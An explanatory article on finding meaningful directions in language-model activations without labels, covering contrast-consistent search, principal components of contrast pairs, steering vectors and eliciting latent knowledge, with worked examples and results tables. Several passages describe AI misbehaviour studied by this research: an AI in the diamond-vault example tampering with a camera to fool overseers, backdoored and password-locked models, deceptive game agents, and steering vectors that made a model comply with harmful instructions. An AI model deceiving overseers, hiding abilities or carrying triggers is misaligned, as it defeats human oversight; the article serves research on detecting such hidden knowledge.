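# Finding meaningful directions in a language model's activations without labelled examples

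## Directions, labels and what a search without labels still assumes

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that some directions in the space of activations track things people can name, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is favourable. Adding a vector along such a direction to the activations can also change what the model writes. Researchers usually find such a direction by having people sort examples into two groups and then comparing the groups' activations. Unsupervised methods look for directions without this sorting. They would be most useful where nobody can sort the examples reliably, but their results are also hardest to check in those cases.

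### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream, and each block adds its output to that vector, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries.

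A direction is a unit vector, an arrow of length one, in that space. To read with it, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. The resulting number tells how far the activation lies along the direction. A linear probe is a small classifier that works this way: it takes such a weighted sum, adds a constant and squashes the result into a probability, while the model itself stays frozen. To write with a direction, one adds a multiple of it to the activation as the model runs:

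$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's weights do not change. A direction may predict a concept well even if adding it to the activation has little effect.

Whether one direction stands for one concept is an empirical question. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) cites considerable evidence that high-level concepts lie along single directions, but it also cites features that need several dimensions at once.

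### The labelled method in four reviews

The simplest labelled method takes the mean activation of the positive examples and subtracts the mean of the negative ones. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and people had sorted four film reviews:

| Review | Label | Activation | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| B | positive | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
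| C | negative | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| D | negative | (0, 2) | 1.6 |

The positive mean is (4, 5) and the negative mean is (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The readings in the last column separate the two groups, with a natural cut-off at 3.9, halfway between the group averages. A fifth review with activation (3, 4) would have a reading of 5.0 and count as positive. In steering, the undivided difference is added to an activation. Adding it to review C's activation gives (5, 4), which is the same as review A's.

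Real cases differ mainly in size. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) uses the same subtraction and lists earlier work that found directions for sentiment, refusal, sycophancy and persona traits.

Labels do not guarantee a direction that captures only the intended concept. The two groups often also differ in length, syntax, vocabulary or answer format, a problem that *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats as central, and the subtraction includes all these differences. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering works on average but varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours. This may be partly because a single vector combines several differences. In one attention head of a Llama 2 model, Feng and colleagues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5%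 to 74.5% by changing one entry out of 128, while steering the whole head reached 73.7% at best.

### Why labels may be missing

Correct labels require someone who knows the answer. For some questions nobody does, and for others people are confidently wrong in ways the model has learned from them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) notes that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and that one trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters can't detect. If the same people label the data for a probe, the probe is trained on their mistakes too.

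*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the underlying problem. A model may encode facts that its outputs do not show and that people cannot check for themselves, and the problem is how to get the model to report them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can also look good. Suppose the designers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using human labels from easy cases where people can tell what happened. Two different reporters would fit those labels. One translates the system's internal representation of the vault into an answer, and the other predicts what a person watching the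 video would believe. They give the same answers on correctly labelled easy cases. Where a label is wrong, the reporter that predicts human belief fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) add in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they know. Even a perfect answer key would only show what is true of the world, not what the model encodes about it. In small test cases, researchers can avoid this problem by planting the hidden fact themselves. For example, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* reports training a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it, and then trying to recover the word.

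Labels can also be missing because nobody has thought of the behaviour, so nobody can collect positive examples of it. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Andrew Mack connects this to safety testing. Models respond so differently to different phrasings that an evaluator who fails to draw out a dangerous ability cannot tell whether the model lacks it or another prompt would draw it out. The behaviour might also be a backdoor, which someone has trained the model to show only when a particular trigger is present.

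### Grades of supervision

"Without labels" covers several arrangements, which differ in how much people still supply.

| What people supply | What they leave open | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sorted into positive and negative | Nothing about the target | Difference of means, labelled probe |
| Contrast pairs, unsorted | Which text of each pair is correct | Contrast-consistent search, top principal component of the differences |
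| A handful of ordinary prompts | Which concept or behaviour to look for | Unsupervised steering vectors |
| A single prompt | Which concept or behaviour to look for | Unsupervised steering vectors, principal components of repeated samples |

The labelled methods that Mack lists are supervised because somebody specified the target beforehand, regardless of how many examples they use. Some use a whole data set of pairs, some use a single pair, and one uses a single prompt.

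A contrast pair consists of two texts that differ only in the answer given, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give the two texts in a pair confident probabilities that add up to one. The main alternative takes the difference between the two activations of each pair and finds the top principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. Neither method needs to know which text is correct, but both need the pairs, which take a good deal of human judgement to create. Someone has to choose questions with exactly two exclusive answers and write out both, so that truth is one of the few things that can differ within a pair. The other obvious difference is the final word. Burns and colleagues remove its effect by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text, and the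 average "No" activation from that of every "No" text.

They also balanced their data sets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires labels. If "Yes" were instead correct nine times in ten, the average "Yes" activation would contain much of whatever marks a true statement, and subtracting it would weaken the signal the search depends on. Mack argues more generally that CCS and principal component methods do without labels but still need carefully constructed contrastive data.

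Some methods don't fit into a single row of the table. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that share a question but differ in a persona phrase, such as "You are honest". Nobody marks which completion is better, and the model generates no completions during training. But whoever wrote the phrases chose the target in advance and knew which phrase was meant to produce honesty.

Some methods use ordinary prompts instead of pairs. An unsupervised steering vector is one that an optimiser has adjusted to change later activations as much as possible, without a target behaviour. Mallavarapu and Gu also need no pairs. They sample 30 completions of one prompt, average the activations over each completion, and take the top two principal components of the 30 averages. People still choose the prompts, and their choice affects what the search finds. In a later comment, Mack reports that with ten or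 more prompts the search for steering vectors tends to find many vectors for the most "salient" concept in the set. When the prompts were harmful instructions, it found vectors that made the model comply with them. On a model whose designers had locked its mathematical ability behind a password, it found vectors that restored some of the ability. Neither search used labels, but both used prompts that someone had picked and that had a great deal in common.

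When labels are available, methods that don't use them tend to do worse. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, a probe trained with labels answered 83.7% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten data sets, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Mallavarapu and Gu found in preliminary tests that steering vectors made with labels had stronger effects than those made without them.

### Sign and meaning

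Without the labels, the top principal component of the four film reviews' activations is about (0.55, 0.84), close to the labelled direction of (0.6, 0.8). But (−0.55, −0.84) lies on the same line, and the activations vary exactly as much along it, so the activations alone don't determine which end is praise. CCS leaves the same ambiguity. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two texts of a pair are as confident as 0.1 and 0.9, and both pairs add up to one, so a detector of falsehood can do as well as a detector of truth.

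For their main results, Burns and colleagues chose the sign by scoring both readings of the probe on the test set and keeping the more accurate one. This step, which Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation, uses labels only to make one binary choice, but it means reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. Burns and colleagues also propose a way to fix the sign without labels. If a probe puts two statements in opposite classes, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the probe's classification of the joined statements shows which class means "true". This works only if the model can handle such combinations. Mallavarapu and Gu use a second language model to choose the sign. It compares texts written under steering in each direction, names the difference in one word, and picks the text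 that shows more of it.

Not knowing what a direction means is a larger gap than not knowing its sign, which is only a binary choice. Suppose the activations of reviews A, B, C and D are instead (10, −1), (−2, 11), (7, −5) and (−5, 7). The group means are still (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the labelled method returns the same direction as before, because the extra variation affects both groups equally and cancels in the averages. However, the top principal component is now about (0.70, −0.72), which puts A and C on one side and B and D on the other. If A and C happen to be long reviews and B and D short ones, the search has worked correctly but found length, and somebody hoping for sentiment would misinterpret the result.

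Mallavarapu and Gu used the same procedure to find directions in two models. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched a stylistic quality that people had independently asked for. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% did, and the leading components mostly reflected structure and formatting. Unsupervised steering vectors are also interpreted only after they are found, when people read what the steered model writes and propose a name. A name that fits a few outputs is a hypothesis about the direction, and other prompts may show that it is wrong.

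### Four views of what the searches find

Researchers disagree about how reliably such a search finds the feature they want. Burns and colleagues argue that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a model satisfy, so a search for logical consistency has a good chance of finding it. Another interpretation of the same results is that the method works because of the contrast pairs. The differences within well-built pairs vary most along the truth direction, so almost any standard method will find it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these methods return whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may be knowledge or something unrelated. Mack treats a direction as important if a small push along it greatly changes the model's later layers, and interprets the direction only after the search.

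## The view that logical consistency picks out truth

A language model computes many features of any text it reads, and its activations aren't labelled to show which one tracks truth. Burns and colleagues propose to find it using logical consistency. The answer to a clear-cut question cannot be both "Yes" and "No", so a feature that tracks truth must take opposite values on the two texts of a contrast pair. There is no reason to expect this of most other features. For example, whether a text mentions an animal or sounds formal is the same for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A search for a direction whose values flip within every pair should therefore pass over such features, without anyone having to know which answer is right.

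The argument works only if the model's activations represent truth. Burns and colleagues expect them to because truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may represent it even where its training leads it to write something false. The argument also requires that few other features satisfy the same logical constraints. This is an empirical guess, and Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the training objective built on those constraints.

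### From a question to a probability

CCS starts from unsorted contrast pairs. For a film review, both texts in a pair might contain the question of whether the review is positive or negative, with one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researcher runs both texts through the frozen model and keeps the activation of each text's last token, by default from the last layer. $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ denote the two activations of pair $i$.

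The next step subtracts each side's own mean:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average activation over all texts with the first answer, and $\mu^-$ is the average over all texts with the second. Without the subtraction, a probe could satisfy the objective perfectly by distinguishing the two answer words.

A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1:

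$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $\theta$ holds one weight per entry of the activation, and $b$ is a constant. A weighted sum of 2.2 gives a probability of about 0.9, and a sum of −1.4 gives about 0.2. The search returns $\theta$, scaled to length one, as the direction.

Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

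$$L = \underbrace{\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Burns and colleagues run the optimiser from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which also needs no labels.

To answer a question, they average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\right)$$

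For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 this gives 0.85. Averages above 0.5 go into one class and the rest into the other.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out what this rule comes to. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+)$ is larger than $p(x_i^-)$. Both probabilities use the same $\theta$ and $b$, so the condition reduces to $\theta \cdot (\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)) > 0$. The final answer depends only on the difference between the two activations, and true statements don't have to lie on one side of a fixed boundary. Fry and colleagues also advise against taking the outputs as probabilities. They trained CCS on two parts of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose encoder reads the input and whose decoder writes the output. On a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, the encoder's probe gave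 the more extreme probabilities but was right 52% of the time, while the decoder's probe was right 98% of the time. (UnifiedQA had BoolQ in its training data, which may account for the second figure.)

### Why the loss has two terms

Four pairs of outputs show how the terms work together.

| $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
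| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one. Training with the consistency loss alone could therefore produce a probe that has learned nothing. The confidence loss adds 0.25 for each such pair. A probe that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss, but it assigns zero probability to both answers to every question, so its consistency loss is 1 per pair. The two losses sum to zero only when the probe outputs 1 for one answer and 0 for the other.

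Burns and colleagues read the confidence loss as a second logical rule, the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. This reading is looser than the one for consistency, because a careful reasoner who is unsure of an answer may give both texts a probability of 0.5, which the confidence loss penalizes. Burns later wrote in an online discussion that the confidence loss did not seem quite what one wants and that he would like to see it improved.

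### Choosing which class means "true"

The loss is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it does not determine the direction's sign, and the main results use whichever labelling was more accurate on the test set. If a probe's answers were random, this rule would raise its accuracy on 400 test questions from 50% to only about 52% on average. The rule matters more for a direction that marks truth on one data set and falsehood on another, because that direction would have a high score on both.

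Compound statements could show which of the probe's two classes means "true" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in class A and "Madrid is in France" in class B. Joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, while joining them with "or" makes a true one. If the probe puts the "and" sentence in B and the "or" sentence in A, then A means "true". If it puts both sentences in the same class, the test doesn't identify the "true" class, and one tries another pair.

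Burns and colleagues described this as possible in principle but did not use it in their main evaluation. Burns later doubted that the open models of the time handled "and" and "or" well enough for a linear probe to be accurate on such sentences. Later results are mixed but better for newer models. In about 500 evaluations, *CCS on compound sentences* found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to transfer to compound ones in Llama 2 70B, but transferred to some extent in Llama 3 70B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B generalised to both "and" and "or" sentences, and did noticeably better on "and" for several topics.

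The fix doesn't need high accuracy because it only has to settle one binary choice. If the probe were right on 60% of compound sentences and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 of them would give the correct sign about 97% of the time. However, errors in the same direction would not average out, and a probe that responds to the word "and" itself would make such errors.

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised, but this has not become common practice. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) trains CCS without labels, then uses its training labels to decide whether to flip the score. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for such probes, deals with the ambiguity in the score's sign by Platt scaling, which rescales a classifier's raw scores and normally needs labelled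 examples.

### Results on six models

The original experiments used six models from 2019 to 2021, all much less capable than current ones. RoBERTa and DeBERTa only encode text. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder. GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from those before it, as today's chatbots do. The ten data sets covered sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, question answering and everyday physical reasoning. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each data set (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine phrasings of the prompt per data set.

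"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compares CCS with the model's own answers. The zero-shot method asks the question without examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the calibrated version shifts the threshold until each answer is chosen half the time. Calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The paper also reports the accuracy of a probe trained with labels, as a ceiling for CCS.

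| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by four points on average, about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the labelled probe. Without T5, the lead would shrink to just under two points. But CCS's accuracy varied less across phrasings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

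The main finding, that a search with no labels could compete with the model's own answers, holds up. It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from the training, because 50% is too low a baseline. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* argues that CCS should be compared with a probe with random weights, which also does better than 50%. In experiments by Fry and colleagues on three models and five data sets, random directions averaged 63.9% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.1%. Burns agreed that the baseline was a good point, but replied that even where random directions do best, the improvement from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth.

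Another concern is that CCS might only recover what the model was about to output. To test this, Burns and colleagues gave Amazon reviews with no masked words to a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. They also put the label "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt and read the activation at the end, where the output should contain little information about the label. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for an adapted zero-shot method that used the outputs. So the activations can contain an answer that the outputs express poorly, at least for sentiment, which is one of the easiest tasks in the collection.

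### Transfer and training on a few pairs

A probe could do well on one data set by learning a peculiarity, such as which answer tends to be correct. Burns and colleagues therefore trained CCS on each data set and tested it on all the others, including ones with very different answer words. In most cases the transferred probe did about as well as one trained on the test data set. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across data sets, slightly above the 71.2% average for probes trained and tested on the same data set. Burns and colleagues suggest that the difference between right and wrong answers is especially pronounced on easy tasks, so training on them gives a cleaner direction.

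Transfer between tasks is good evidence against the simplest artefacts, but weaker evidence for a single direction of truth, for two reasons. The means were subtracted separately for each data set, so the probe benefited from unlabelled examples of the new task. And if the general scoring rule was used here too, the better of the two labellings was chosen on each test set, which would hide any reversal of sign between tasks.

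CCS also needs very little data. When trained on 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, up to the full set, with 32 random draws at each size, it often did well with few pairs and sometimes with only one, although results varied a good deal between data sets. These tests used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and data set, and finding that prompt requires labels.

The paper takes the success of training on a single pair of texts as a sign that truth is easy to find in the activations. The result also makes logical consistency less convincing as an explanation. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a huge range of directions give the two texts in one pair confident, opposite readings. If training on that pair still finds truth, consistency cannot have done it by ruling out the other directions. The difference between the two activations must already have pointed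 largely towards truth. A simpler method in the same paper fits this explanation, since the top principal component of the differences reached 70.1% with no consistency loss.

### Misleading prefixes

CCS is meant to recover what a model represents when its outputs are wrong, so Burns and colleagues tried to make the outputs wrong. They put a list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt. One answer was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question badly, even if it represents the right answer internally.

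The misleading prefix greatly reduced calibrated zero-shot accuracy only on UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Averaged over the five models, zero-shot accuracy fell by under two points and CCS accuracy stayed at 71.2%. On DeBERTa, however, the prefix reduced CCS accuracy by about three points and zero-shot accuracy by less than one.

Burns and colleagues add two caveats to the UnifiedQA result. First, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have been confused by the unfamiliar format instead of imitating falsehoods. As some evidence for imitation, they show that on film reviews the prefix moved UnifiedQA's most probable outputs away from "positive" and "negative" towards irrelevant words and numbers, but confusion could also explain this. Second, the robust result came from the encoder. When they trained CCS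 on the decoder, which is closer to the output, accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as zero-shot accuracy had. So the experiment shows that an earlier part of this model kept usable information while the later part was disrupted. It doesn't establish that the model knew the correct answers but gave false ones.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) varies the premise before a statement, measures how the outputs of CCS and of probes trained on labelled data change, and concludes that truth directions are sensitive to context. Some sensitivity is appropriate, since a premise can bear on whether a statement is true, but it means we can't assume that these probes read a fixed store of beliefs.

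### Changing the loss

If logical consistency picks out truth, weakening the consistency loss should worsen results and strengthening it should improve them. Several groups have since altered the loss and mostly found the opposite.

Fry and colleagues replaced it with a simpler expression. For a direction of length one, let $\sigma_d^2$ be the mean squared reading of the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$, and let $\sigma_m^2$ be the mean squared reading of the sums $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) + \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

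$$L_{MD} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Minimising it makes the differences large and the sums small. Small sums favour consistency, because with $b = 0$ the two probabilities add up to one exactly when the two readings sum to zero. A larger $\lambda$ therefore puts more weight on consistency.

With $\lambda$ at 0.9 or above, this loss gave directions much like those of CCS. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.63, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS. Tuning $\lambda$ for accuracy raised the average accuracy to 75.6%, from 71.1% for CCS, and the best value was often close to 0, where the sums have little or no effect. On BoolQ with the UnifiedQA encoder, accuracy rose from 52% to 78% at $\lambda = 0$. Because the tuning used labels, a label-free search could not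 simply reproduce this gain, but the result shows that the weight CCS puts on consistency can make it worse at finding truth.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the CCS loss at a time. They used Llama-2-7b and a symmetric confidence loss from Farquhar and colleagues, which is also small when either probability is close to 1. For the pair (0.9, 0.2), this loss is 0.01 instead of 0.04. They trained 30 probes per setting, from different random starts, on five data sets where CCS works well.

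| Data set | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Training with the confidence loss alone kept nearly all of the accuracy, while training with the consistency loss alone lost most of it. Confidence alone has a trivial solution, as noted earlier, but these probes could not reach it. They had no constant $b$, and each side's activations averaged to zero, so no probe could push every "Yes" text towards 0 at once. Probes settling on 0.5 do not fully explain the poor result for consistency. When Schouten and Bloem fixed the length of $\theta$ and removed directions along which the data do not vary, accuracy hardly recovered.

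They argue that consistency is easy to achieve wherever activations barely vary. If both texts of every pair have readings near zero, the readings cancel whatever the logical relation between the texts. The confidence loss steers the search towards directions with more variation, where cancelling is informative. They conclude that the search should seek *relative* consistency, meaning sums that vary little compared with the activations themselves, and they recast CCS as an eigenvalue problem on that basis. So they keep a role for consistency, but only in combination with variance, which Burns and colleagues do not mention in their logical argument.

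Other variants use logical consistency differently. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses the prior knowledge that two classes exclude each other, trains many probes with losses from information theory and combines their votes. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use logic to check a CCS probe after training. They pair a harmless statement with a harmful opposite, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and measure how often the probe accepts or rejects both statements. If the probe gives 0.92 to the harmless statement and 0.14 to the harmful one, their contradiction index is about 0.20. If it gives 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77. Larger models had higher accuracy and more consistent scores. But a probe that detected harmfulness rather than truth would pass this check equally well.

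### Autoregressive models

Among the models that Burns and colleagues averaged, GPT-J had the lowest CCS accuracy. Fry and colleagues found a worse result on GPT-Neo, another autoregressive model, where CCS averaged 55.1% and random directions averaged 56.0%. A labelled probe reached 75.8%, so the activations contained a fair amount of information that CCS failed to find. This was a serious weakness because nearly all current language models are autoregressive.

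The poor results seem to come partly from where one reads the activation. In his reply to follow-up experiments, Burns discusses a finding that CCS on GPT-J depends heavily on the last tokens of the input, especially in the last layers, and that probes on earlier layers are less sensitive to format. Bashkansky and colleagues replicated earlier work, investigated what caused the poor results, and improved CCS on autoregressive models. They also added an early-exit baseline, which takes the model's answer from an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. This is a fairer comparison than the final output, because an intermediate layer may already contain a better answer without any probe.

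As the table above shows, CCS is close to perfect on simple factual statements with Llama-2-7b, so an autoregressive design does not in itself prevent the method from working. CCS is still unreliable on harder tasks. Schouten and Bloem used activations from layer 16 at the answer token and found average accuracies of 59% on a set of cause-and-effect questions and 54% on a set that tests whether one sentence follows from another. On another set of the latter kind, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the random starting point.

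*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested CCS on judgements closer to current uses and compared it with a newer method that also needs no labels. On school mathematics, CCS scored 67% and the newer method 77%; on questions that invite common misconceptions, 63% and 91%; and on preferences between chatbot answers, 53% and 68%. The test conditions favoured CCS, whose scores came from its best layer and the better of its two signs. The misconceptions test is the most informative of the three, because the original reason for searching without labels was that what people say can differ from what is true.

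### Lying, and whether the model evaluates the statement

According to Burns and colleagues, CCS can work only if a direction in the activations separates true from false inputs well enough that a probe trained with labels would succeed. This requires the model to be able to evaluate whether a statement is true, and to actually do so while processing it. A model that can answer a question when asked may not evaluate the truth of every sentence it processes. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when these conditions hold. A CCS probe may therefore fail because the model lacks the knowledge, does not use it on that text, or represents it somewhere the search did not cover.

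They also did not test CCS on a model that lies, because they knew of no suitable test. As an example of where CCS might help, they describe an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players have reasons to deceive one another. The agent's statements would be unreliable by design, but it might still represent internally whether it was lying. The misleading prefix is not a substitute for such a test, because UnifiedQA's training gave it no reason to deceive anyone.

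*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provided a partial test by training models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and answer truthfully when the name is "Alice". The research group EleutherAI used these models to test a follow-up to CCS that replaces the loss with separate terms for variance, negation consistency, agreement between paraphrases and, optionally, labels. The group trained probes on easy questions in prompts with "Alice" and tested them on harder questions in prompts with "Bob". The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

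All the differences were small, and the team called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. Averaged over layers, the best settings scored 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple difference of means computed with labels. The best settings all included the variance term and left out negation consistency, and the consistency term made results worse on average across layers. The probes read activations at the answer token, a position that the models' fine-tuning had not covered, and this flaw in the test could account for some of these results.

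## The view that contrast pairs and variance do the work

On this view, the contrast pairs produce the result and the consistency loss adds little. After each side's mean is subtracted, the two activations in a pair differ in few ways, because both texts contain the same question and the subtraction has removed the average effect of the answer word. If most of the remaining difference is truth, any standard method for finding the main pattern in a set of vectors should find it, with or without the consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues credit this point to Scott Emmons, who made it in 2023 using the accuracies that Burns and colleagues had published.

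### Principal components of the pair differences

The simplest such method takes the difference between the two centred activations of each pair:

$$d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$$

These differences average to zero, because each side does. For a unit vector $w$, the reading $w \cdot d_i$ tells how far the difference lies along $w$, and the mean squared reading is the variance along $w$:

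$$V(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)^2 = w^\top \Sigma\, w, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction $w$ along which the variance is largest. This is the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$, the direction that the matrix stretches most without turning it. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Pairs with a positive reading go into one class and the rest into the other.

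Squaring makes labels unnecessary. Suppose the activation of a true text minus that of its false partner is always the same vector $t$. Then $d_i$ is $t$ when "Yes" is correct and $-t$ when "No" is correct. The squared reading is $(w \cdot t)^2$ either way, so the variance is largest when $w$ points along $t$. But squaring discards the sign. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a majority vote over labelled examples at each layer.

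Burns and colleagues point out a weakness of variance as a criterion. If a network's activations along one direction doubled and the later weights that read them halved, its behaviour would stay the same, but the variance along that direction would quadruple. Their second method therefore looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, however far apart these are. It minimises the variance within the two groups as a share of the total:

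$$L(w) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{w \cdot d_i \mid w \cdot d_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{w \cdot d_i \mid w \cdot d_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{w \cdot d_i\}}$$

Readings of −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 give a loss of about 0.005, while readings of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give 0.4. PCA would select the second set because its variance is higher (5 compared with 4.01). No formula gives the best $w$ here, so an optimiser runs from 20 random starting directions and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

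### How close the simpler methods come

Burns and colleagues tested both methods in the same setting as CCS.

| Model | CCS | Top principal component | Two-peaked search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| T0 | 77.6% | 65.3% | 79.0% |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

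On average, the top principal component reaches over 98% of CCS's accuracy and 95% of its margin above 50%. The 1.1-point gap in accuracy is not much larger than the 0.8 points that Burns and colleagues give as an upper bound on the standard error of such averages. PCA was also about as robust as CCS to the misleading prefixes, averaging 70.0% with them and 70.1% without, so that robustness doesn't depend on the consistency loss either.

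The averages make the methods look more alike than they are. CCS beats PCA on four of the five models, by more than three points on T5 and UnifiedQA, and PCA's average is close mainly because of RoBERTa. The averages also leave out T0, where PCA is 12 points behind. T0 was trained on these tasks, which was a good reason to exclude it when comparing CCS with the model's own answers, but matters less when comparing two searches on the same activations. With T0 included, CCS leads PCA by about three points and the two-peaked search by less than one.

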